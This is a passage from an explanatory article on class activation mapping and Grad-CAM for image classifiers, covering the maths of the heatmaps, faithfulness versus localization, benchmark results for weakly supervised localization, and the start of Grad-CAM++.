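# Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM: how image heatmaps are made and whether they show what a model uses

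## What a class activation heatmap shows and which parts of the network it reads

Class activation methods are techniques for explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that gives a picture a label such as "train" or "boat". They turn numbers from inside the classifier into a heatmap, a coloured layer over the picture whose warm areas are supposed to have counted towards the label. The methods belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make trained models open to inspection. Researchers devised them for convolutional neural networks, the design that dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020.

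Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM) in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, but it works only on networks with a particular ending. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) removed that restriction in *Grad-CAM*, the version a reader is most likely to meet. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) counted 31,032 citations for the Grad-CAM paper and 545 for Eigen-CAM, a later variant. Medical researchers often use these methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a scoping review, found Grad-CAM or a CAM variant in 21 of 32 studies. Researchers also use them on vision transformers, a newer design with a different internal layout. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a similar method to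 these networks.

### From pixels to a class score

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a 50-layer network, ResNet-50, that is a convenient example. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers (red, green, blue) for each pixel. The first layer has 64 filters, which are small blocks of weights that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter.

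In the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a filter covers 5 by 5 pixels of a 32 by 32 colour image. At each position, the filter multiplies 75 pixel values (5 × 5 × 3 colours) by its weights, then adds the products and a constant to give one number. The filter fits into 28 positions across and 28 down, so the result is a 28 by 28 grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel. Six filters give six feature maps, each showing roughly where in the image one visual pattern is present.

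After the filtering, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. Without a nonlinear step such as this between them, a stack of convolutional layers would be equivalent to a single linear operation, however many layers it had. The next layer slides its own filters over the stack of feature maps instead of over pixels, and later layers do the same with the maps they receive. The network learns the filters' weights during training. Filters in the first layer often end up matching edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colours, while deeper filters, according to Li and colleagues, tend to pick up larger structures such as eyes or letters.

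Later layers have smaller grids. In ResNet-50 the grids shrink from 112 by 112 to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 by 7, while the number of feature maps grows from 64 to 2,048. Each cell in the last grid corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the picture. Its value depends on a wider area than that, because each layer combines neighbouring cells from the layer below, but the cells keep their layout, so the top left of the grid still corresponds to the top left of the picture.

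Then the network throws the layout away. Global average pooling replaces each 7 by 7 feature map by its average, leaving 2,048 numbers with no location attached. The final layer has a list of 2,048 weights for each of its 1,000 classes; it multiplies the averages by the weights for "train", adds them up, and the total is the class score for "train", or logit. A last step called softmax turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that sum to one:

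$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(S_{c'})}$$

Suppose there were only three classes, with scores of 5 for train, 3 for boat and 1 for horse. Softmax gives the train a probability of about 87%. If the boat score rises to 5, the train's probability drops to just under 50%, although its own score has not changed. This is a good reason to explain the score rather than the probability, and Grad-CAM does use the score before softmax.

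The other ingredient is the gradient, which measures how much the class score changes per small change in a number the network computes along the way. The course notes for Stanford's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describe the whole network as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores, so a gradient can be calculated for any such number. For example, if raising one value in a feature map from 0.80 to 0.81 lifts the train score from 5.0000 to 5.0002, the gradient of the score with respect to that value is 0.0002 / 0.01 = 0.02. A negative gradient means that raising the value lowers the score. Every cell of every feature map has its own gradient, which makes 100,352 of them in the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50. Backpropagation, the procedure also used in training, computes them all in one backward pass.

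A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If several layers with ReLUs follow, changing the value from 0.80 to zero may alter the score by much more or less than the gradient predicts. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) lists this as the weakness of all gradient-based methods, because they measure local sensitivity, which may not match causal contribution.

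### The common recipe

To make a heatmap, one first chooses a class $c$ to explain and a target layer, the layer whose feature maps will go into the picture. The class need not be the one the network put first. Each feature map $A^k$ then gets a channel weight $\alpha_k^c$, a single number for the whole map, and the rest is addition. Eshghi and colleagues write the form that most of the methods share as

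$$L^c = h\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

where $h$ is usually a ReLU. An invented example with a 2 by 2 grid and three feature maps is enough to see it work. One map responds to rails, one to the front of a locomotive and one to water. Let the channel weights for "train" be 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5, and for "boat" −0.4, 0.1 and 1.2.

| Cell of the grid | Rail map | Locomotive map | Water map | Sum for "train" | Sum for "boat" |
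|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locomotive | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Pond | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.0 | 2.4 |
| Rails | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | −1.6 |

The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero. Dividing by the largest remaining value then scales each map to between 0 and 1. The train map has 1 on the rails, 0.17 on the locomotive and 0 elsewhere, and the boat map has 1 on the pond. Both maps combine the same feature maps, but with different weights.

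Class discriminativeness is how much the maps for different classes differ on the same image. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part. Selvaraju and colleagues use the term more strictly, for maps that localize the target category, but localization is better treated as a separate property.

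The ReLU and the scaling both remove information. The pond counted against "train", so the ReLU removes it from the train map. Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because they want only features with a positive influence on the class, and they say negative values probably belong to other categories in the image. They add that without it, the maps sometimes highlight other classes and localize worse. The scaling removes the absolute size of the evidence. The pond in the boat map is exactly as red as the rails in the train map, though the sums behind them were 2.4 and 3.6, and a class with a very low score can get a map as vivid as that of the top-scoring class.

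The last step is to stretch the small grid to the size of the photograph and colour it. Grad-CAM uses bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest cells. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, call the stretching acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. But it adds no information. The soft contours of a published heatmap are interpolated from only 49 numbers for a 7 by 7 grid, or 196 for the 14 by 14 grid of VGG, an older network often used in the Grad-CAM experiments. The colours are a convention. In the opening figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks high values in the Grad-CAM maps, but blue marks evidence in the maps of another method beside them.

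A class activation heatmap draws on two parts of the network. Its shapes come from the feature maps at the target layer, and its channel weights carry whatever information the method extracts about the later layers. Earlier layers affect the heatmap only through the feature maps they help produce. The target layer is usually the last convolutional one. Selvaraju and colleagues expected this layer to offer the best compromise between meaningful patterns and spatial detail, since the fully connected layers that follow it in many networks lose location information.

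The methods differ mainly in how they weight the feature maps. CAM takes the weights from the final layer, and Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map. Score-CAM masks the input image with each feature map and uses the masked image's class score as the weight, while Ablation-CAM bases the weight on how far the score falls when a feature map is removed. These methods can produce different heatmaps from the same network and image, which is a reason not to treat any one of them as a direct record of the model's reasoning.

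### Where the object is and what the model used

In the invented example, the heatmap for the class "train" was brightest on the rails. Whether that makes it a bad heatmap depends on what it is for.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a classifier that recognized trains by the presence of rails, boats by the presence of water and horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs. Such a model is called a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that was thought to be able to count around 1900. The horse answered correctly about 90 percent of the time, but it took its answers from the reactions of the person asking. A Clever Hans predictor does well on its test set, where trains stand on rails and the horse pictures carry the watermark, but fails when these cues and the objects no longer appear together.

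Draelos and Carin use the same case to argue that an explanation should highlight the tracks if the model used them to identify the train. Such a heatmap has faithfulness, meaning that it agrees with the image regions on which the model's output depends. Localization is agreement between the heatmap and a region that people have marked as the object (or, in a medical image, the lesion). If the train classifier relies on the tracks, a faithful heatmap will localize the train poorly.

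The usual measure of localization shows how far apart they can get. Intersection over union, or IoU, is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap G|}{|H \cup G|}$$

Here $G$ is the region people marked and $H$ is the part of the heatmap above some cut-off. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, keep values above 20% of the maximum before drawing a box around them. For example, the train might fill 12 cells of a 7 by 7 grid and the track 8 others. A heatmap that marks exactly the 8 track cells has an IoU of 0 because it doesn't overlap the train. Another that marks 12 cells, 10 of them on the train, has an IoU of 10 / (12 + 12 − 10), or about 0.71. If the model relied on the track, the second map would have the higher IoU even though only the first shows what the model used.

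Draelos and Carin conclude that nobody should use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct. Doing so assumes that the model always uses the object, but people want explanations because they are unsure of that. IoU is informative when there are already grounds to trust the explanation method, because a low value then suggests that the model relies on the background or on objects that tend to appear with the target. If neither the model nor the method is known to be reliable, a low IoU could mean a bad model or a bad map. A high IoU is only slightly more informative, since a map can land on the object for reasons unrelated to the model's computation.

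From the start, the question of whether a heatmap shows what the network used has been mixed up with the question of whether it locates the object. Zhou and colleagues define a class activation map as indicating the regions the network used to identify a category, which is a claim about faithfulness. But they test their maps largely by how well boxes drawn from them fit the objects. Selvaraju and colleagues tested the two properties separately. They define faithfulness as the ability to explain accurately the function the model has learned, and concede that a fully faithful explanation might have to be the entire description of the model, which no one could read.

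Faithfulness is also much harder to check. People can outline a train in an image, but they can't outline what a network used. Draelos and Carin remark that if people could do that, explanation methods would be unnecessary. They hold that only a mathematical proof about a given type of network can establish faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues relied on an experiment in which they covered patches of the image and compared the change in the score with the heatmap. Requiring a proof seems too strict, since covering a patch does test what the output depends on, though imperfectly, and no proof is available for many networks.

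Even a faithful heatmap shows only which part of an image the network used. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 search-engine images for each, and it reached 82% accuracy on their test images. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. Because these lie on the person, comparing such heatmaps with outlines of the people would not have revealed a problem. Identifying gender as the cue also took the pattern of errors and a count of the training images. The network was mistaking female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, and 78% of the doctor images showed men while 93% of the nurse images showed women. With more male nurses and female doctors in a training set of the same size, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set.

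## Class activation mapping with global average pooling

In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, CAM, the original method, takes the weight for each feature map directly from the linear layer, so it doesn't have to estimate how much each map matters. Zhou and colleagues showed that changing the order of the sums in the class score formula gives the heatmap.

### Exchanging the sums

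Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ in cell $(i,j)$ of the grid, $N$ the number of cells, $w_k^c$ the final layer's weight for feature map $k$ and class $c$, and $b_c$ a constant for the class, called the bias. The class score is then:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Averaging and weighting are both linear, so the network would get the same score if it first added up the weighted feature maps and took the average afterwards:

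$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map, and its average equals the class score without the bias term. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it has little or no effect on classification. They also write the pooling as a sum instead of an average, which only changes the scale of the map.

Take two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid, with class weights of 1 and 0.5:

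$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \quad M = 1\cdot A^1 + 0.5\cdot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both feature maps average 1, so the class score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The average of $M$ is (4 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4, also 1.5. The top left cell therefore contributes 1 to the score, and the two lower cells contribute 0.25 each. Setting the top left cell to zero in both feature maps lowers the score by exactly 1, to 0.5. For changes of any size, the score changes by exactly as much as the cell's contribution, because everything after the feature maps is linear. In this sense, CAM exactly decomposes the class score at the last convolutional layer.

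The average of $M$ equals the score only if the negative values are kept. If the second weight were −0.5, the lower cells of $M$ would both be −1 and the score would be 0.5. A ReLU would set those cells to 0 and raise the average to 1, twice the score. Zhou and colleagues' formula has no ReLU, though later papers often write CAM with one.

The predicted label also depends on how the scores of different classes compare, not on one score alone. A cell that adds 1 to both the train score and the boat score is bright in both maps but doesn't affect which score is higher. Subtracting one map from the other before any scaling shows what separates the two classes. The result is an exact decomposition of the difference between their scores, again apart from the biases.

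None of this applies exactly to pixels. The value 4 in the top left cell is the output of many convolutions and ReLUs and, like every cell's value, it depends on a larger area of the image (its receptive field) than the block underneath. Painting over that block would also change neighbouring cells, and might not reduce the 4 to zero. Zhou and colleagues are right that $M_c(i,j)$ gives the importance of the activation at a grid position, but the derivation doesn't cover their next step, which is to enlarge the map to the size of the image and read off the most relevant image regions.

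### Which networks qualify

The sums can be swapped only if nothing nonlinear comes between the feature maps and the class score. ResNet-50, GoogLeNet, InceptionV3 and DenseNet all end in pooling and a single linear layer. AlexNet and VGG end in several fully connected layers with ReLUs, so CAM cannot be applied to them as they are.

Zhou and colleagues rebuilt such networks by replacing the last layers with a new convolutional layer of 1,024 filters, followed by global average pooling and a linear layer. They then trained the rebuilt networks further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. GoogLeNet already ended in global average pooling and a linear layer, but they rebuilt it too because its last grid, at 7 by 7 cells, was too coarse for accurate bounding boxes. Cutting the network off at an earlier layer gave a grid of 14 by 14 cells.

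These changes raised the share of validation images for which the network's first choice was wrong from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet brought its error back down to 44.9%. For someone who wants an explanation, perhaps a bigger problem than the lost accuracy is that the heatmap explains the rebuilt network, which has different weights from the original and may rely on different things. Grad-CAM takes its channel weights from gradients, so the network doesn't have to be rebuilt.

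### From heatmaps to boxes

CAM soon became a standard tool for weakly supervised localization, which means finding objects with a model trained only on image-level labels. These labels take less work to produce than boxes, which have to be drawn by hand for every object. To turn a heatmap into a box, Zhou and colleagues apply their 20% cut-off, take the largest connected area and draw the tightest box around it. The ImageNet benchmark allows five guesses per image, each consisting of a class and a box. It counts the image as correct if at least one guess has the right class and a box whose IoU with the annotated box is at least 0.5.

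The rebuilt GoogLeNet failed on 42.9% of the test images. A more elaborate rule, with a tight and a loose box for each of the top two classes and one loose box for the third, reduced this to 37.1%. Zhou and colleagues call their result surprisingly close to the 34.2% error of AlexNet trained with box annotations. But AlexNet was an older and weaker network, and GoogLeNet trained with boxes had an error of 26.7%. Zhou and colleagues had also found that the elaborate rule helped on the validation images, which have box annotations, so those annotations had some influence on the result.

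The boxes were still accurate enough to improve species recognition on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. There, 41.0% of the boxes reached an IoU of 0.5, against 5.5% by chance. Cropping the photographs to these boxes raised recognition accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%, and cropping to the annotated boxes raised it to 70.5%.

### Why the map covers only part of the object

A typical class activation map of a dog is bright on the face and weak on the body and tail. Training rewards the network for the right label, so if the face is enough to tell a dog from everything else, training does little to make the network respond to the rest. Zhou and colleagues expected average pooling to help because every part of the object that produces high values raises the average, whereas max pooling keeps only the highest value of each feature map. The difference was small, with a top-5 localization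 error on the validation set of 43.0% for average pooling and 45.3% for max pooling.

If the classifier recognizes dogs by their faces, a map that highlights only the face is faithful to the classifier, but a bounding box drawn from it leaves out the dog's body. Most later researchers tried to get better boxes by changing the training so that the network would respond to more of the object.

One remedy is to hide parts of the training images. In *Hide-and-Seek*, Singh and Lee (2017) divide a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 16 square patches and hide each with 50% probability, making a new random selection every time the image comes up in training. When the dog's face is hidden, the network can get the label right only from other parts, such as the legs or the tail. At test time the network receives the whole image, and CAM produces the map as usual.

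Singh and Lee fill the hidden patches with the average colour of the training set, which keeps the expected output of the first layer's filters about the same. Black patches would give those filters inputs that never occur at test time. With AlexNet, hiding patches of mixed sizes raised the share of boxes with an IoU above 0.5 from 54.9% to 58.7% when the correct class was given, but lowered classification accuracy from 60.2% to 58.7%. It also made the choice of pooling almost irrelevant, since max pooling rose from 50.4% to 59.3%, slightly above average pooling with the same patches.

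Adversarial erasing removes the most distinctive part on purpose instead of leaving it to chance. The procedure in *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing* (2017) runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute a class activation map for each training image.
2. Cut the map at a threshold and record the region above it as part of the object.
3. Replace the pixels in that region with the average pixel value of the training images.
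4. Train a classifier on the altered images, which now has to find other evidence, and repeat until too little is left for reasonable classification.

The recorded regions together form the estimate of the object. This takes a lot of computation because each round needs its own training run. *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2018), or ACoL, applies the same idea in one network with two parallel classifiers. The first finds its most distinctive region, the network erases that region from the feature maps, and the second learns from what remains. The final map combines the maps from both classifiers.

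Both remedies train a new classifier that responds to more of the object. The wider map may well describe that new classifier faithfully, but it doesn't explain the original one any better. It is also hard to know when to stop erasing, because once the dog is gone, the best remaining evidence for the class may be the lead or the lawn.

### What later methods gained over CAM

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) argued that the steady progress suggested by results published up to 2019 was mostly an illusion. The best reported accuracy had risen from 43.6% with CAM to 48.7% on ImageNet, and from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB. This measure allows one guess per image and requires both the class and the box to be correct.

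Choe and colleagues first argue that image labels alone cannot determine where an object is. Suppose 90% of the water patches in a photo collection come from duck pictures, but only 60% of the webbed-foot patches do, because geese and gulls also have webbed feet. A scorer that has learned these proportions perfectly gives water 0.9 and feet 0.6, so any cut-off low enough to keep the feet also keeps the water. They prove more generally that, even with perfect knowledge of how strongly each kind of patch is associated with the label, a perfect outline is possible only if every part of the object is at least as strongly associated with the label as every background patch. A better heatmap method would not solve this, though adding photographs of water without ducks would help.

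In practice, the missing information came from tuning. Every method after CAM added settings, such as the size of the hidden patches or the erasing threshold, and researchers chose them by looking at where the boxes fell. Singh and Lee picked their cut-offs of 20% and 30% after inspecting a few results on training images. Others compared settings on the test set. Because researchers used different amounts of box information in this way, the reported gains could reflect more tuning as easily as better maps.

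The choice of cut-off also affects comparisons between methods. CAM's map of a duck has a sharp peak on the face, while the maps from Hide-and-Seek and ACoL are flatter and spread over the body. At a fixed cut-off of 20%, the flatter map may give a larger and better box, but the boxes hardly differ when each method uses its own best cut-off. The usual localization accuracy figure also requires the right class, so a better classifier can score higher even if its boxes are no better.

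Choe and colleagues kept these conditions the same for all methods. They split each dataset into a training set with image labels only, a small separate set with boxes or outlines for tuning, and a test set for the final result. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method, and evaluated it with the correct class and its best possible cut-off. The comparison covered three networks (VGG, InceptionV3 and ResNet-50) and three datasets, and took about 9,000 GPU hours. Besides Hide-and-Seek and ACoL, they tested three other methods. SPG trains on object masks derived from its own activations, ADL erases high-scoring regions inside a single network, and CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another and mixes the labels.

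| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Blob in the image centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |
| Training on the tuning set | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |

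The rows for the five later methods show the difference from CAM in percentage points. The ImageNet and CUB figures are the share of images whose box reaches an IoU of 0.5, and the OpenImages figures measure how well the map ranks object pixels above background pixels. The best of the later methods gains 0.2 points over CAM on average. ACoL and ADL tended to be more accurate with settings that erased less.

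The last two rows are also discouraging. A blob in the middle of every image, with no learning, scores within 11.5 points of CAM because photographers tend to centre their subjects. A simple network trained directly on the few annotated images meant for tuning (about five to ten per class on CUB and ImageNet) beats every weakly supervised method on average. Its lead is largest on CUB, where all the classes are birds, so even one image per class provides 200 examples of the same kind of object.

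The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), repeats the comparison with a stricter procedure. It averages over IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and it uses the network from the end of training because earlier peaks in localization accuracy are mostly noise. This time CAM came first with 64.5, and the five later methods scored 0.5 to 3.7 points lower.

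Shorter training may have put some methods at a disadvantage. ADL had a published accuracy of 52.4% on CUB with VGG, but Choe and colleagues got only 39.2%, which they attribute to their reduced training schedule. This weakens the conclusion about ADL, but it can hardly explain why none of the five methods consistently outperformed the others across nine combinations of network and dataset.

### Localization in 2025 and 2026

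Despite this criticism, researchers still use annotated boxes to select the model and, on the test set, to set the cut-off, as Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. The protocol of Choe and colleagues also uses these boxes to find the best possible cut-off, which no one could know in a real application. When Murtaza and colleagues selected models by class labels alone and estimated the cut-off from the image itself, localization got significantly worse. When they used automatically generated boxes instead, localization on ImageNet and CUB was comparable to that with manual boxes.

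Much of the newer work uses heatmaps as seeds for segmentation, in which a second network learns to outline objects from the heatmap's rough regions, so the map's boundaries matter more. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) obtains these boundaries from the classifier's early layers. It first computes the gradients of the class score at several layers and adds up the positive ones, which gives a detailed but noisy map. It then groups positions with similar early-layer features into regions and replaces the values in each region with their average.

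On the validation images of the PASCAL VOC segmentation benchmark, Region-CAM raised the mean IoU from 45.3% with CAM to 58.4%. On ImageNet, it got both class and box right for 51.7% of the images, 4.5 points more than LayerCAM, a method that weights each cell by its own gradient. That figure needs the same caution as the older ones, because the choice of network can matter more than the gain from a new method. Choe and colleagues got 51.8% with plain CAM on ResNet-50 and its best cut-off, but only 45.5% on VGG.

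Region-CAM assumes that all points in a region carry the same meaning and should therefore have the same value. This is sensible for outlining a dog but doubtful for explaining a classification, because the averaging can colour a patch of fur that resembles its surroundings even if the class score doesn't depend on it. Cai and Abhayaratne acknowledge that the aims differ, and note that methods built for faithful explanation may highlight the background, while segmentation needs the complete object.

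Other researchers refine the maps with foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many uses. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) can supply clean outlines, and CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and texts, can help pick out the regions that match a class name. Cai and Abhayaratne object that SAM learned from more than a billion object masks, so a method that uses it no longer relies on image-level labels alone. Tuning on boxes raises the same objection on a much smaller scale. The objection matters less to someone who only wants good outlines.

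In their 2026 review, Eshghi and colleagues list sensitivity to prompt wording, biases from pretraining and evidence from mixed sources as the recurring weaknesses of such methods. Mixed evidence is the most serious of these when the goal is to explain a classifier. If SAM extends a bright spot on a dog's face to the outline of the whole dog, the localization improves, but the added area comes from what SAM learned about object shapes and is not evidence about the classifier.

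## Weighting feature maps by gradients: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM

In networks such as VGG, no single weight connects a feature map to a class, so Grad-CAM has to work one out from gradients.

### The Grad-CAM algorithm

With the same notation as for CAM, let $g^k_{ij} = \partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ be the gradient of the class score with respect to one value in a feature map. Selvaraju and colleagues compute the heatmap in five steps:

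1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the target layer.
2. Choose a class $c$ and backpropagate from its score to the target layer, which gives a gradient for every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get its channel weight, $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}$.
4. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight and add up the results.
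5. Set the negative sums to zero with a ReLU.

This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, while covering the image patch by patch takes a forward pass for every patch.

The gradient in step 2 lets Grad-CAM treat the nonlinear layers after the target layer as a linear function, whose slopes it measures at the given image. Selvaraju and colleagues call the resulting channel weights a partial linearization of that part of the network.

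Step 3 is harder to justify. The gradient may be large in one corner of a feature map and negative in another, and the average merges them into a single number. In *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) object that nobody had explained why the average should be the right weight. The experimental support is also weak. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the largest gradient in each map instead of the average, the share of ImageNet images with a wrong class or box rose only from 59.65% to 59.96%. They suggest that an average is less sensitive to noise.

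Leaving out the ReLU made a much bigger difference in the same test, raising the error to 74.98%. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the increase to evidence for other classes, but they draw their boxes around values above 15% of the maximum, a cut-off that would exclude negative values anyway. The extra errors more likely come from rescaling the map so that its lowest value becomes 0. If the values run from −2 to 4, a background cell with a value of 0 ends up at 0.33, which is above the cut-off, so the box spreads to include it.

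Selvaraju and colleagues recover what the ReLU discards by reversing the sign of the gradients. They call the result a counterfactual explanation, and it highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. The reversal flips the sign of every sum, so the ReLU keeps the cells it previously removed. In the invented example with the train and the pond, the ordinary map for "train" shows the rails and the locomotive, while the counterfactual map shows only the pond.

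Another of their variants uses the absolute value of each gradient, so evidence against the class counts as evidence for it. This makes little sense as an explanation, yet it lowered the localization error slightly, to 58.19%. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the test hardly penalizes a map for highlighting the wrong class.

The score can be any differentiable output, such as the score for an object class, the probability of a caption or the answer to a question about a picture. When a network is asked the colour of a fire hydrant with a red base and a yellow cap, the map for "red" covers the base and the map for "yellow" covers the cap.

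Grad-CAM can also locate an object when the network gives its class almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness to adversarial noise, but it also means that the map doesn't show that the network has all but ruled out the class.

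### Why Grad-CAM equals CAM in some networks

In the networks that suit CAM, the class score is the sum of the feature maps' averages, each multiplied by its class weight $w_k^c$, plus a bias. Raising one value $A^k_{ij}$ by a small amount raises the average of its feature map by $1/N$ of that amount, and the score by $w_k^c$ times as much again. The gradient is therefore

$$g^k_{ij} = \frac{w_k^c}{N}$$

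in every cell. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, so the channel weight is also $w_k^c/N$, and the weighted sum of the feature maps is

$$\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} = \frac{M_c(i,j)}{N}$$

This is the class activation map divided by the number of cells. Scaling the map for display removes this factor, leaving Grad-CAM's ReLU as the only difference. Selvaraju and colleagues state in their main text that the two sets of weights are equal, but the proof in their appendix includes the factor.

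The toy example for CAM had a 2 by 2 grid and class weights of 1 and 0.5. Grad-CAM's channel weights are a quarter of these, 0.25 and 0.125:

$$0.25\begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + 0.125\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.25 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

These are the cell contributions already found with CAM, so at the last convolutional layer of a network like ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's sums before the ReLU give the same exact decomposition.

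The proof doesn't extend to VGG, where the gradient usually differs from cell to cell, so averaging it loses information about where a feature matters. HiResCAM, a later method, therefore multiplies each cell by its own gradient.

### Localization and trust experiments, 2016 to 2019

The original evidence for Grad-CAM dates from 2016 to 2019 and comes from networks such as AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet. Selvaraju and colleagues tested localization on VGG-16 with its published weights, drawing boxes much as Zhou and colleagues had done. With one guess per image, Grad-CAM failed on 56.5% of the ImageNet validation images, against 57.2% for CAM on its rebuilt version of VGG. With five guesses, CAM failed less often, on 45.1% of images against 46.4% for Grad-CAM. Boxes based on pixel gradients did worse than both, failing on 61.1% with one guess.

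Grad-CAM's lead at one guess comes from the classifier, since a wrong class also counts as a failure. The original VGG-16, used for Grad-CAM, misclassified 30.4% of the images, and the network rebuilt for CAM misclassified 33.4%. Subtracting these from each method's failures leaves 26.1% of the images with the right class but a wrong box for Grad-CAM, and 23.8% for CAM. As a share of the correctly classified images, that is 37.5% and 35.7%. CAM's boxes were thus slightly better, and Grad-CAM's advantage was that it kept the original, more accurate network.

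The pointing game, which tests whether the highest point of a heatmap falls on an object of the right class, gave a clearer result. Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules so that a method had to produce maps for the network's top five classes and could reject a class if its map never rose above a threshold. Rejecting an absent class counted as a hit, so the score reflects both finding objects and recognizing that a class is absent. Grad-CAM scored 70.6%, and c-MWP, a method that traces the strongest signals back through the network, scored 60.3%.

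Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether people could tell a stronger network from a weaker one by looking at explanations. The stronger was VGG-16, with a mean average precision of 79.09 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, and the weaker was AlexNet, with 69.20. They used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so the predictions didn't show which network was stronger. Fifty-four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw one explanation from each network and rated their relative reliability from −2 to +2, with positive ratings favouring VGG-16.

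The average rating was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the heatmap with a finely detailed gradient image, and +1.00 with the detailed image alone (guided backpropagation). A rating of 1 means "slightly more reliable", so the workers preferred the better network in both conditions, and most of the effect appeared without Grad-CAM. The workers may have preferred VGG's pictures because they looked cleaner. With only two networks, the study can't separate that from a real ability to judge reliability. It also left out misclassified images, where a user would most need a warning.

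### Grad-CAM++ and several objects of the same class

Grad-CAM++, published in 2018, addresses a problem Grad-CAM has with images that contain several objects of the same class. Suppose a photograph shows a large dog and a small dog, and each activates a different 4 by 4 feature map. The large dog fills four cells and the small dog fills one. Let the values and gradients be 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives the first map a weight of 4/16 and the second 1/16, so the small dog appears only a quarter as bright as the large one, even though all five cells affect the score equally.

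Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a sum in which every cell has its own coefficient $a^k_{ij}$:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(g^k_{ij}\big)$$

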